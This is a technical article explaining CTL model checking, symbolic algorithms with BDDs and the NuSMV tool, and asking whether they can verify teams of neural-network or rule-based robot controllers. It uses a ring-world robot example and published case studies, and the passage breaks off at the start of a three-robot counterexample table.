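# Can CTL Model Checking on Finite Abstractions Verify Learned Multi-Agent Controllers?

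## The question, and the concepts it rests on

Model checking is an automatic way to determine whether a system can ever do something it must not. An engineer describes the system as a model with finitely many states and writes the requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then examines every state the model can reach. If the requirement fails, the program normally returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that leads to the violation. Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, introduced the method in the early 1980s. Engineers have since used it on communication protocols, spacecraft software and the control system of a Dutch storm surge barrier, where it exposed serious design flaws, as Baier and Katoen report in *Principles of Model Checking* (2008).

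Suppose no two robots in a team may ever collide. If the robots follow hand-written rules and move between finitely many places, a model checker can prove that no reachable state is a collision. But many robots and simulated aircraft are now controlled by neural networks, which are functions from observations to actions whose parameters are learned in training. Can a model checker prove the same thing about several such networks acting together?

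Positions, speeds and headings are real numbers, so the team has infinitely many states, and a method that visits states one by one never finishes. Baier and Katoen count data that range over infinite domains among the weaknesses of model checking. A large but finite number of states is a lesser problem. They report that checkers that list states individually can handle 10⁸ to 10⁹ states, and that checkers with cleverer data structures have handled up to 10⁴⁷⁶ in special cases.

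The other obstacle is that nobody has a list of the transitions. In an exercise at Harvey Mudd College, students translate a four-state machine into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker for the logic CTL, and then check formulas about it. They can do this because their diagram shows every transition. A trained network comes with weights instead of a diagram, so the only direct way to learn where a robot goes from a given state is to run the network on that state.

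### States, paths and safety

A toy example helps with the definitions. Two robots move through a corridor with two lanes, north and south, and five columns. Both start in the north lane, with robot A at the west end driving east and robot B at the east end driving west. At each tick, both robots advance one column. A robot changes lanes as it advances if anything is ahead in its lane, and otherwise goes straight. A robot that reaches the far end stays there.

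A transition system consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, the possible steps between states, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. In the corridor, a state must include both robots' positions, because neither position alone determines what happens next. The combined state of all agents and their environment at one moment is called the joint state. With ten squares per robot, there are 100 joint states, and the ten in which both robots are on the same square are labelled "collision". A third robot would bring the total to 1,000. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which a possible step connects each state to the next. A state is reachable if some path from an initial state passes through it.

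Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The lecture *Temporal logic, CTL* (Tripakis, 2019) offers a mnemonic in which your fears are safety properties and your goals in life are liveness properties. The practical difference is that a finite run can violate a safety property, since nothing that happens after a crash undoes it, but cannot violate a liveness property, since the good thing may still happen later.

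A state can look harmless even when a failure can no longer be avoided. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gives the example of a car that has not hit anything yet but is travelling too fast to brake before the obstacle. Checking the present state alone would miss this, so the paper tests whether any reachable state is in the unsafe set.

### What CTL can express

Computation tree logic (CTL) represents the future as a tree that branches wherever a state has several possible next states. Each of its temporal operators has two letters. The first is A (on all paths from here) or E (on some path from here). The second is X (in the next state), F (at some point), G (always) or U (until). In the syntax given in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020), course slides based on Baier and Katoen's chapter, every X, F, G or U must have its own A or E directly in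 front of it. For F, G and U, the present state counts as part of the future.

| Formula | Holds in a state when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EX p | some next state has p | EX collision: a crash may come at the next tick |
| AX p | every next state has p | AX moving: the team will be moving at the next tick |
| EF p | some path reaches a state with p | EF home: the robots may get home |
| AF p | every path reaches a state with p | AF home: the robots get home whatever happens |
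| EG p | some path has p in all its states | EG waiting: the robots may wait forever |
| AG p | every path has p in all its states | AG not-collision: no reachable state is a collision |
| E(p U q) | some path reaches q, with p in every state before | E(apart U home): the robots may get home without coming close |

Several of these operators are abbreviations. AG p means "not EF not-p", AF p means "not EG not-p", and EF p means E(true U p), so the checking algorithm needs procedures only for EX, EG and EU. A system satisfies a formula when the formula holds in every initial state.

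CTL operators can be nested, which sets CTL apart. A bad controller can easily satisfy AG not-collision by stopping two robots nose to nose and keeping them there. AG EF home rules this out because it requires some path home from every reachable state, so any reachable deadlock away from home violates it. It does not guarantee that the robots ever arrive. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) show this with a small system in which AG EF p holds although one path stays forever in a state without p.

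For a learned controller, whether AG EF home holds can depend on the environment as much as on the controller. A trained network normally gives the same action for the same input, so the branching in the tree has to come from elsewhere, usually from the environment. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, use a frozen lake as their running example. The agent picks a direction on a three-by-three grid, and the ice carries it that way or to the left or right of it. EF home holds there if some series of slips brings the agent home. So even when home can always still be reached, the controller may need luck to get there.

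A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula describes a single path rather than a tree, and a system satisfies it when all its paths do. For plain collision avoidance, the choice of logic makes no difference, because "always not-collision" in LTL and AG not-collision in CTL hold for the same systems. However, AG EF home has no LTL equivalent. Farzan's slides show why with two vending machines. One leaves both soda and beer possible after the customer pays, while the other blocks one of the two buttons at the moment of payment. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula distinguishes them, but CTL can express that both drinks remain possible after payment. Some LTL properties also have no CTL equivalent.

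Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces CTL's "all paths" and "some path" with bounds on probability. A typical requirement is that the probability of ever colliding stays below 1%. Checking this requires a model with a probability for every step, which CTL does not need. However, PCTL can allow for very unlikely collisions, while the CTL property AG not-collision fails if even one path collides, however improbable that path is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) criticizes worst-case analysis of aircraft on these grounds, because one acceleration pattern that pilots would hardly ever fly is enough to make the whole system count as unsafe.

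### Why the object of verification is the closed loop

Most of the networks in this literature are feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs plus a constant, and every layer but the last then replaces negative results with zero (the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

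Such a function cannot collide with anything. A collision involves positions, and positions change through physics and through what the other agents do. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, therefore define the whole arrangement at once. For controllers without memory their equations come down to three lines:

- oᵢ = obsᵢ(x): agent i observes some part of the environment state x.
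- aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ): its network πᵢ turns the observation into an action.
- x′ ∈ τ(x, a₁, …, aₙ): the environment moves to one of the next states that τ allows, given the actions of all n agents.

The third line feeds back into the first, which is why the system is called a closed loop. The function τ returns a set of states so that it can account for wind, slipping wheels and anything else outside the agents' control. If the controllers have memory, the joint state also includes its contents. These lines define a transition system with infinitely many states, and claims about the team refer to this system.

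Much of the work on verifying neural networks addresses the narrower, open-loop question of which outputs a network can give for a certain range of inputs. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table. One much-studied property requires the system to command a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, object that such properties do not guarantee safety, because they leave out how the aircraft responds to the advisory, which may change a second later.

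The gap widens with several learned controllers. In the corridor, either robot alone gets past any single parked object by seeing it in its lane, moving over and driving on. When the two robots meet, each controller does what it did correctly in every solo test. Both robots start in the north lane, see each other and move over, which puts them face to face again in the south lane, at columns 2 and 4. Both move over once more and arrive together on the north square of column 3.

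Baier and Katoen give a similar example without robots. One process adds 1 to x while x is below 200, another subtracts 1 while x is above 0, and a third sets x to 0 when it reaches 200. Together they can take x below 0, even though their tests seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens if the second process tests x at 200 and the third resets x to 0 before the second subtracts. The second has already passed its test, so it subtracts 1 and leaves x at −1.

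In general, a stricter test of each agent alone cannot close the gap. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that, for tool-using agents that exchange messages, no method of approving agents one at a time can identify exactly the pairs that are safe together. For robots the reason is simpler: a collision is "an inherently pairwise predicate" (*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, 2026), so a formula about one network's inputs and outputs cannot express it. Checking agents individually may be enough in special cases, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists as an open question when such checks guarantee the safety of a team.

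### Proof, counterexample, estimate

Bak and Tran produced all three kinds of evidence for ACAS Xu, so their paper shows how much the three differ. They used a version of the system that rounds each state to a grid before the networks run, and searched backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet of each other. The search usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute, and when they replayed such runs on the original networks without rounding, these failed too. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. A counterexample like this shows that the system is unsafe, however many other flights are uneventful.

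For comparison, they simulated 1.5 million random encounters and repeated the batch a hundred times. When the two aircraft flew at the same height throughout, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the height difference closed during the encounter, the average fell to 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. Someone who ran only one such batch would very probably have seen no near-collisions, even though the system does fail. This kind of estimate can accurately measure how often failures occur under the tester's sampling distribution, but it is of little use for determining whether a failure exists. A single simulated encounter, such as the one in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) in which ten aircraft all follow the same learned policy, is even weaker evidence because it covers only one of infinitely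 many paths.

A proof covers all the paths. Bak and Tran restricted the speed of the controlled aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. For that range, their program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system never lets an encounter end in a near mid-air collision if the two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the distance at which the system begins to give advice. They add that the original system is not necessarily safe just because the rounded one is.

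The proof also depends on every assumption in its environment model, including that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the aircraft obeys each advisory at once. These idealisations make the counterexamples more serious, since the system fails even in easy conditions, but they weaken the proof, since real intruders turn and real sensors err. Baier and Katoen write that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". This limitation is especially important for trained policies, because most methods in the survey by Marzari and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated.

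A model that records positions only at clock ticks can miss a collision that happens between them. If the corridor is shortened to four columns, the two robots face each other in the south lane after one tick, with A at column 2 and B at column 3. Both then change lanes and advance, which puts A at column 3 and B at column 2. They never share a square at a tick, so AG not-collision holds and a model checker will prove it, but two real robots would have collided halfway through the second move. Bak and Tran also check for collisions only once per second, though they note that established techniques could extend their analysis to the time in between. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) goes further and lets the controller itself act in continuous time, and some of the resulting verification problems are hard for the best existing network verifiers.

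## How a symbolic model checker decides a CTL formula

A model checker decides a CTL formula by computing the set of states in which the formula holds and then testing whether every initial state is in that set. It therefore doesn't have to list the paths the formula quantifies over, which are infinite in length and usually infinite in number.

The checker evaluates a formula with several operators from the inside out. To decide AG EF home, it first collects the states labelled "home", then the states in which EF home holds, and finally the states from which every path stays inside that second set. It therefore needs only one procedure for each of the basic operators EX, EG and EU.

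### Searching backwards from the bad states

The basic operation, Pre, takes a set of states Z and returns its predecessors, the states from which at least one step leads into Z. If Z is the set of states where p holds, Pre(Z) is the set where EX p holds.

Let "bad" be the set of collision states, and suppose the formula is EF bad. A collision can still happen from a state if the state is already a collision, or if a collision can still happen from one of its next states. The set Z of all such states therefore satisfies

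Z = bad ∪ Pre(Z).

A solution of an equation like this is called a fixpoint, because putting Z into the right-hand side gives Z back. There can be several solutions. The set of all states is always one, since every state has a next state, and taking that solution would make every system look unsafe. EF bad is the smallest solution, or least fixpoint. The checker finds it by starting from the empty set and applying the right-hand side again and again:

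Z₀ = ∅, Zₖ₊₁ = bad ∪ Pre(Zₖ).

Z₁ is the set of collisions, Z₂ adds the states one step away from a collision, Z₃ adds those two steps away, and so on. The sets never shrink and the system is finite, so eventually a round adds no states. The search then stops, and the current set contains exactly the states that satisfy EF bad. AG not-bad holds in exactly the remaining states.

### Two robots on a ring

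Two robots drive in the same direction around a ring of four cells. Their positions are x1 and x2, and the gap g = (x2 − x1) mod 4 is how many cells robot 2 is ahead. Gap 0 is a collision. At gap 3, robot 1 is directly in front of robot 2, so robot 2 stays still. At any other gap, the model allows robot 2 either to stay or to advance one cell.

Robot 1 can follow either a reckless rule, under which it always advances, or a careful rule, under which it stays when g = 1, meaning robot 2 is directly in front of it, and otherwise advances. The gap grows by one when only robot 2 moves, shrinks by one when only robot 1 moves, and otherwise stays the same. Because the gap never changes by more than one, the robots cannot pass through each other between ticks.

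| Gap now | Next gap, reckless rule | Next gap, careful rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under the reckless rule, the backward search starts with {0}. Gap 1 can lead to gap 0, so the second round gives {0, 1}. Gap 2 can lead to gap 1, so the third gives {0, 1, 2}. Gap 3 can lead to gap 2, so the fourth gives all four gaps, and a crash is possible from every starting gap. Under the careful rule, the search also starts with {0}, but only gap 0 can lead to gap 0. The second round adds nothing, so AG g≠0 holds from gaps 1, 2 and 3.

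In the input language of NuSMV, the reckless version looks like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  x1 : 0..3;
  x2 : 0..3;
DEFINE
  g := (x2 - x1 + 4) mod 4;
INIT
  g != 0;
ASSIGN
  next(x1) := (x1 + 1) mod 4;
  next(x2) := case
    g = 3 : x2;
    TRUE  : {x2, (x2 + 1) mod 4};
  esac;
CTLSPEC AG (g != 0)
```

The braces in the second-to-last assignment line contain the values between which robot 2 may choose. For the careful version, only the line for robot 1 changes:

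```
  next(x1) := case
    g = 1 : x1;
    TRUE  : (x1 + 1) mod 4;
  esac;
```

The listing has 16 joint states, four for each gap. Both robots' rules depend only on the gap, so the search over positions goes through the same rounds as the search over gaps. The formula is false for the first version and true for the second.

The checker can also build the counterexample from the rounds of the search. Under the reckless rule, gap 3 enters the set in round four, so it must have a next state that entered in round three. That state has a next state from round two, and so on back to a collision. The resulting run has the gaps 3, 2, 1, 0, and no shorter run leads from gap 3 to a crash. In this run, robot 2 stands still three times while robot 1 keeps driving, which shows the designer what went wrong. *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke,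 Grumberg and colleagues, describes an efficient algorithm for producing such traces.

Other formulas need other kinds of counterexample. If AF home fails, the counterexample is a run that enters a loop and never gets home. If AG EF home fails, the checker can show a run to a state from which home is unreachable, but proving that home is unreachable requires checking every run from that state.

### Runs that go on forever

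A state that satisfies EG p must satisfy p, and at least one of its next states must also satisfy EG p. This gives the equation Z = p ∩ Pre(Z). The smallest solution is always the empty set, and EG p is the largest, called the greatest fixpoint. To find it, the checker starts with all states and, in each round, removes those that don't satisfy p or have no next state left in the set.

Under the reckless rule, the checker first removes gap 0 when computing EG g≠0. Gaps 1 and 2 can each repeat, and gap 3 leads to gap 2, so it removes no others. From gaps 1, 2 and 3, the robots can therefore avoid a crash forever, provided that robot 2 happens to move on whenever robot 1 is right behind it. A crash is still possible from each of these gaps. For EG g=3, the set ends up empty. The first round leaves only gap 3, and the second removes it because gap 3 always leads to gap 2.

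The set of states satisfying E(p U q) is again the least solution of an equation, Z = q ∪ (p ∩ Pre(Z)). EF bad is the special case in which p is true everywhere and q is bad. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) derives this equation and the one for EG from the meaning of the operators.

The until operator helps to catch an error that is easy to make in such models, which is to accept a route through a crash as a way back to safety. AG EF g=2 requires that the robots can always get back to opposite sides of the ring. It holds even under the reckless rule, because the robots can drive on after a crash in the model, and the only way from gap 1 back to gap 2 goes through gaps 0 and 3. AG E(g≠0 U g=2) excludes routes through gap 0. Under the reckless rule, the search for the inner formula starts with {2}, adds gap 3 and stops, so gap 1 does not satisfy it and the whole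 formula fails. Under the careful rule, the same search reaches gaps 1, 2 and 3, and the whole formula holds from all three.

A property sometimes fails only because of a path that nobody considers realistic. Under the careful rule, AF g=2 fails at gap 1 because robot 2 might stand still forever while robot 1 waits behind it. Burch and colleagues handle this with fairness constraints, which are conditions that a path must satisfy infinitely often to count. CTL cannot express this restriction directly, so they change the meaning of A and E to "all fair paths" and "some fair path". If the constraint is g≠1, the endless wait no longer counts and AF g=2 holds at gaps 1 to 3. This result assumes that robot 2 eventually moves.

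### Sets of states as Boolean functions

The procedure so far works with any way of storing sets. An explicit checker keeps a list or table of states. A symbolic checker stores a set as a Boolean function that is true for exactly the states in the set.

Two bits are enough for the gap, with g = 2a + b. The set {0} becomes ¬a ∧ ¬b, and the set {0, 1} becomes simply ¬a. The transition relation, which is the set of all possible steps, becomes a function T of four bits. Two of these, a and b, describe the present gap, and the other two, a′ and b′, describe the next one. For the careful rule,

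T = (¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ (a′ ↔ b′)) ∨ ((a ⊕ b) ∧ (a′ ⊕ b′)) ∨ (a ∧ b ∧ a′ ∧ ¬b′).

The first part covers gap 0. The next gap is then 0 or 3, so the two new bits are equal. The second part covers gaps 1 and 2. The next gap is then 1 or 2, so exactly one new bit is 1. The third part covers the step from gap 3 to gap 2.

The checker can now compute predecessors without visiting any state:

Pre(Z) = ∃a′ ∃b′ (T ∧ Z(a′, b′)).

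The conjunction keeps only the steps that end in Z. The quantifiers then remove the next-state bits, which leaves the states where those steps begin. To compute ∃v f, the checker sets v to 0 in one copy of f and to 1 in another, then joins the copies with "or". For Z = {0}, the conjunction under the careful rule keeps only the step from gap 0 to itself, and quantification leaves ¬a ∧ ¬b. Under the reckless rule, the conjunction also keeps the step from gap 1 to gap 0, and quantification leaves ¬a. The same two operations would give the predecessors of a set with billions of states.

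This is useful only if the functions take up little memory. Most symbolic checkers store them as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph whose evaluation starts at a root vertex. Each inner vertex tests one variable and has one edge for the value 0 and another for the value 1. Following the edges that match an assignment leads to a final vertex, which holds the function's value. In 1986, Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* added two restrictions. The variables must come in the same order on every path, and the graph may not contain duplicate subgraphs or tests whose two edges lead to the same vertex.

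Bryant proved that, under these restrictions, every Boolean function has exactly one graph for a given variable order. Two sets are therefore equal exactly when their graphs match, so the checker can easily detect when a round of the search has added no states. Combining two functions with "and" or "or" takes time at most proportional to the product of the sizes of their graphs.

The size of a BDD depends little on the number of states it represents. The BDD for the set of all states is a single final vertex. The function that is true when an odd number of its n variables are 1 needs only 2n + 1 vertices, so for 100 variables, 201 vertices represent about 6 × 10²⁹ assignments. But a BDD may save no space for a small set. The BDD for the careful robots' T has ten vertices with the order a, b, a′, b′, although T contains only seven steps.

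### Why variable order matters

Bryant's example is a function that is true if both variables in at least one of n pairs equal 1. If the two variables in each pair are next to each other in the order, the graph has 2n + 2 vertices. If the first variables of all the pairs come before all the second ones, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹. For 20 pairs, the first order gives 42 vertices and the second about two million.

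The order matters because it determines how much we must remember as we read the variables one at a time. When the pairs are together, we need to remember only whether a complete pair has already appeared and what the last value was. When they are apart, we must remember all n first members until the second members arrive, so the graph needs a separate branch for each of their 2ⁿ combinations. A good order therefore places variables that interact close together. Finding the best order is computationally hard, but in Bryant's experience someone who understands the application can usually choose an adequate one.

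For some functions, no variable order keeps the graph small. Bryant proved that, for any order, at least one bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs a graph whose size grows exponentially with n. In his experiments, some output bits needed more than 100,000 vertices for numbers longer than ten bits. Models that contain a lot of arithmetic, such as models of neural networks, may have the same problem.

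Burch and colleagues saw both the strength and the limits of BDDs when they verified processor pipelines. Each pipeline read two numbers from four registers, combined them and wrote the result back. The version with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit version that computed only exclusive-or, the transition relation needed 42,000 BDD vertices and verification took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The vertex count grew only linearly with register width.

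They attribute this to the structure of the circuit. They grouped the variables by bit position, and only a fixed number of signals, such as the carry in an addition, pass from one group to the next. They expected the BDDs to become unmanageable if the circuit also had to multiply. So 10²⁹ is not a general measure of what a symbolic checker can handle. The checker can fail on a much smaller system if distant parts of the state depend on each other in complicated ways.

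### From SMV to nuXmv

The checkers of the 1980s listed states explicitly. After Bryant published his algorithms, several groups tried to store the state sets as BDDs instead. By 1989, Coudert, Berthet and Madre had used BDDs to test whether two deterministic machines are equivalent, and Bose and Fisher had used them to check CTL formulas on synchronous circuits, though without liveness or fairness. *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) presented one general method that covers CTL and several other verification problems. The method expresses each problem in a logic with explicit fixpoint operators and evaluates the result with BDDs.

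Carnegie Mellon University developed SMV, the original model checker based on BDDs. Carnegie Mellon and the Italian research institute IRST then rebuilt and extended it as NuSMV. *NuSMV*, by Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, describes the new tool as designed to be an open and robust platform that could also be used in industrial projects. NuSMV 2 was released in November 2001 under an open-source licence.

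*NuSMV 2* (Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) describes how the program prepares an input file before any search begins. The program first expands all modules into one flat list of variables, then encodes every variable in bits. It can also discard variables that don't affect the property being checked. If the ring model included a battery level that neither robot's rule used, this last step would remove the battery from the check of AG g≠0 and make the state space smaller.

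NuSMV 2 also added a second search method, bounded model checking. For LTL formulas, NuSMV writes "there is a violating run of length k" as one large Boolean formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they describe a counterexample. If it finds none, NuSMV increases k up to a limit set by the user. Suppose the reckless robots start at gap 3 and the limit is two steps. The search finds nothing, although a crash is possible at the third step. A bounded search that finds no counterexample is therefore not a proof, unlike a backward search that has reached its fixpoint. Cimatti and colleagues included both BDDs and SAT solvers because they often succeed on different problems.

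NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, first appeared in February 2014. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues describe it in *The nuXmv Symbolic Model Checker*. It keeps NuSMV's algorithms and adds variables that range over all integers or all real numbers, which it handles with SMT solvers. These solvers extend SAT solving to formulas that contain arithmetic. The infinite-state methods in the paper check only invariants, such as AG g≠0, and LTL formulas, so a nested CTL formula such as AG EF home still needs a finite model. These methods are also incomplete for LTL. They eventually find any counterexample that consists of a path into a loop, but they may never reach a verdict when the property holds.

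NuSMV and nuXmv are both still in use and under development. *NuSMV*, the project page of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in Trento, lists version 2.7.1 from September 2025. According to FBK's *Release notes*, nuXmv 2.1.0 from November 2024 added square roots and more trigonometric functions to the operators a model may contain. Since version 2.2.0, other programs can call nuXmv as a library, as FBK's *The nuXmv model checker* explains. nuXmv is free only for academic and other non-commercial use, and FBK distributes it without source code.

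### What the check costs

CTL checking is fast when the model is an explicit list of states and steps, because the running time is proportional to the size of the list multiplied by the length of the formula. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2000), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, trace this result to work from the early and mid-1980s. More processors are unlikely to help much, though. *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* proves that the problem is P-complete for most fragments of CTL, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and probably does not split well into parallel parts.

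But the NuSMV listing gives each robot a variable and a rule instead of enumerating the joint states. Its length therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, while the number of joint states grows exponentially. Twenty robots on the four-cell ring would have 4²⁰ joint states, about a trillion. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states thus takes time exponential in the length of the description.

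Kupferman and colleagues show that this is very unlikely to be just a weakness of the known algorithms. CTL model checking is PSPACE-complete for systems described as several processes running together. This means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the description, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

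Their proof of hardness simulates a Turing machine with simple processes, one for each cell of the tape. Each process records the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's state. When the head moves, the process for one cell passes it to the process for a neighbouring cell. The machine accepts its input exactly when EF accept holds in the combined system. The problem is therefore hard even for a fixed formula of the simplest kind, the kind used to check whether a collision is reachable.

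The other half of the result, a bound on memory, was more surprising at the time because the usual algorithms label every state and seemed to need the whole state space in memory. Kupferman and colleagues instead start at the initial state and recompute intermediate results as needed. Memory use then grows with the length of the formula and only with the square of the logarithm of the number of states. They concede that a practical version would have to store intermediate results and lose some of this reduction in memory.

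The hardness result also applies to BDDs. Burch and colleagues state that their method does not improve the worst case and that its value can be judged only by trying it on systems of practical interest. They also tried to reduce the number of rounds by first computing which states can reach which others in 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the longest distance in the system, but in many cases the BDDs for these intermediate relations were too large to be practical.

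### What the algorithm requires

The fixpoint search needs the transition relation as a formula, because the checker computes predecessors by combining that formula with the formula for the current set. Simulation runs cannot replace it because they show only some of the steps, while computing Pre(Z) requires every step that leads into Z. A single missing step can make the checker report a false AG formula as true. The variables must also range over finitely many values. Otherwise, a fixed number of bits cannot encode a state, and the search may never end.

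The ring meets both requirements because someone wrote robot 1's rule as a line of NuSMV over the values 0 to 3. If a ReLU network chose the robot's move from a measured distance, its weights would still define a formula for the move, but the formula's variables would be real numbers and it would contain a weighted sum for every neuron.

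## What NuSMV has shown about robot teams with hand-written rules

Engineers often design a simple robot's controller as a small state machine, with a few modes such as "drive forward" and "turn back" and fixed conditions for switching between them. Such a controller can go into a model checker almost unchanged. The robot's continuous surroundings still need simplifying, usually by dividing the floor into square cells and allowing only a few headings.

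*Multi-Robot Planning* (Quottrup, Bak and Izadi-Zamanabadi, 2004) used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to check teams of robots. In one scenario, three robots had to pass through a door, and in another, two robots had to swap places in a maze. A robot could enter a cell only if a shared table marked it as free, so collisions were impossible by construction, and UPPAAL confirmed this. Checking whether all the robots could reach their goals was more useful, because a run that proves they can is also a motion plan. For the team at the door, UPPAAL found a plan that took no more than ten time units.

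The paper's collision formula joins the conditions for the three pairs of robots with "and", so it excludes only the case in which all three robots are in the same cell. A model in which only two robots collide would pass. The rule about free cells still makes the conclusion correct, but the check would not have revealed a mistake in that rule.

### A search mission with one modelled aircraft

*Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV* (Sirigineedi, Tsourdos and colleagues, 2010) uses SMV, the predecessor of NuSMV, to check CTL formulas about unmanned aircraft that search an area together. The area is two kilometres by two, divided into 400 square cells. At each decision, an aircraft considers five neighbouring cells in a fixed order of preference, starting with the one straight ahead. It takes the first cell that contains no threat and that no other aircraft has chosen.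 The model has only two headings, north and south, and leaves out the flight dynamics.

Although the mission involves a group, the model contains only one aircraft. For each neighbouring cell, one Boolean variable records whether it contains a threat, and another records whether a teammate has chosen it. SMV may set these variables to any values at any step, so the check covers everything the teammates might do, however many there are, without adding their positions to the state. The check took less than a tenth of a second.

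One of the formulas that SMV confirmed was that the aircraft never enters the cell ahead if that cell contains a threat or a teammate has already chosen it:

AG((threat-ahead ∨ taken-ahead) → ¬move-ahead).

This statement concerns one aircraft's decision rule. It does not rule out a conflict between two aircraft that choose the same free cell at the same moment, because only one aircraft in the model makes choices. Sirigineedi and colleagues assume that messages between aircraft arrive instantly and without errors, and they leave concurrency to future work.

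SMV also found a deadlock. If there are threats in all five neighbouring cells, the rule gives the aircraft nowhere to go. The researchers then reproduced such a case in a simulation, which was sensible because variables that can take any value may combine in ways that never occur in a real mission.

### The alpha algorithm as a finite model

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) models every robot in the team. It studies the alpha algorithm, which Nembrini designed to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot counts the neighbours within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold α, the robot turns back, because a low count suggests that it is leaving the swarm. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing. Other researchers had already tested the algorithm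 on real robots and in simulations, typically with 40 robots for 10,000 seconds.

In the model, a robot has two motion modes, "forward" and "coherence", and its next action depends on the mode and on whether it is in contact with the swarm:

| Mode | In contact | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | drive on | turn round and switch to coherence |
| Coherence | turn left or right and switch to forward | drive on |

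The robots move one cell at a time on a square grid, heading north, south, east or west. The grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. If another robot is in the cell ahead, the robot steps sideways. If both sides are occupied too, it moves back, or stays still if it can't. Radio range is one cell in every direction and α is 1, so a robot is in contact if at least one of the eight cells around it contains another robot. All robots start in contact, and each can start with any heading.

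On a 5×5 grid, each robot has 25 positions, 4 headings and 2 modes, or 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. On an 8×8 grid, three robots have about 134 million. Some ways of modelling turns need extra variables, which raise this to as much as 2.8 billion.

Dixon and colleagues required every robot to be in contact infinitely often, so a robot may lose the swarm but must always find it again. They wrote this in LTL as G F connected for each robot. The CTL formula AG AF connected is equivalent, because both require every path from every reachable state to lead to a state with contact. The requirement is too weak for four or more robots, since a swarm that splits permanently into two pairs still satisfies it, but this did not affect their checks, which involved only two or three robots.

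### Who moves when

A model of several robots also needs a rule for which of them move at each step. Dixon and colleagues tried four such rules, or concurrency modes, and the choice changed the verdict for two robots:

| Concurrency mode | Which robots move at each step | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | all of them | true | false |
| Strict turn taking | one, always in the same order | false | false |
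| Non-strict turn taking | one, in an order that may change after each full round | false | false |
| Fair asynchrony | any one, provided that each robot moves infinitely often | false | false |

The two-robot results cover grids from 5×5 to 8×8, and the three-robot results cover 5×5 and 6×6. On a desktop computer with 3 GB of memory, checking two synchronous robots took less than a second, and checking two robots in the other modes took up to two minutes. Most of the three-robot checks took more than an hour.

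When two synchronous robots drift apart, both lose contact at the same tick, turn round at the next tick and come back together. Under strict turn taking, one robot reacts first. In the counterexample for the 5×5 grid, both robots are heading north when robot 2 moves out of range. Robot 1 acts next, turning round and driving south, away from robot 2. Robot 2 then turns round and follows, and both drive south forever at the same speed, with robot 2 always too far behind to regain contact.

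Fair asynchrony allows even stranger runs, in which one robot takes hundreds of steps while another stands still. Dixon and colleagues had expected this mode to be the most realistic, because real robots have no common clock, but after seeing the counterexamples they decided that synchrony was better. They argue that the real robots move at almost the same speed and check for contact several times per movement step, so two robots that lose contact react almost simultaneously.

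Choosing a model after seeing its result is risky, because it is easy to prefer the assumption that makes the algorithm look correct. But the argument for the synchronous model is based on how the hardware works, and the synchronous runs also resembled what the researchers had observed in real robots. Even under that model, the property failed with three robots.

### Why the third robot gets lost

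NuSMV's counterexample for three synchronous robots on a 5×5 grid is short. Each coordinate pair gives the column and then the row, and driving north increases the row.

| Tick | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), north | (0,1), north | (1,0), south |
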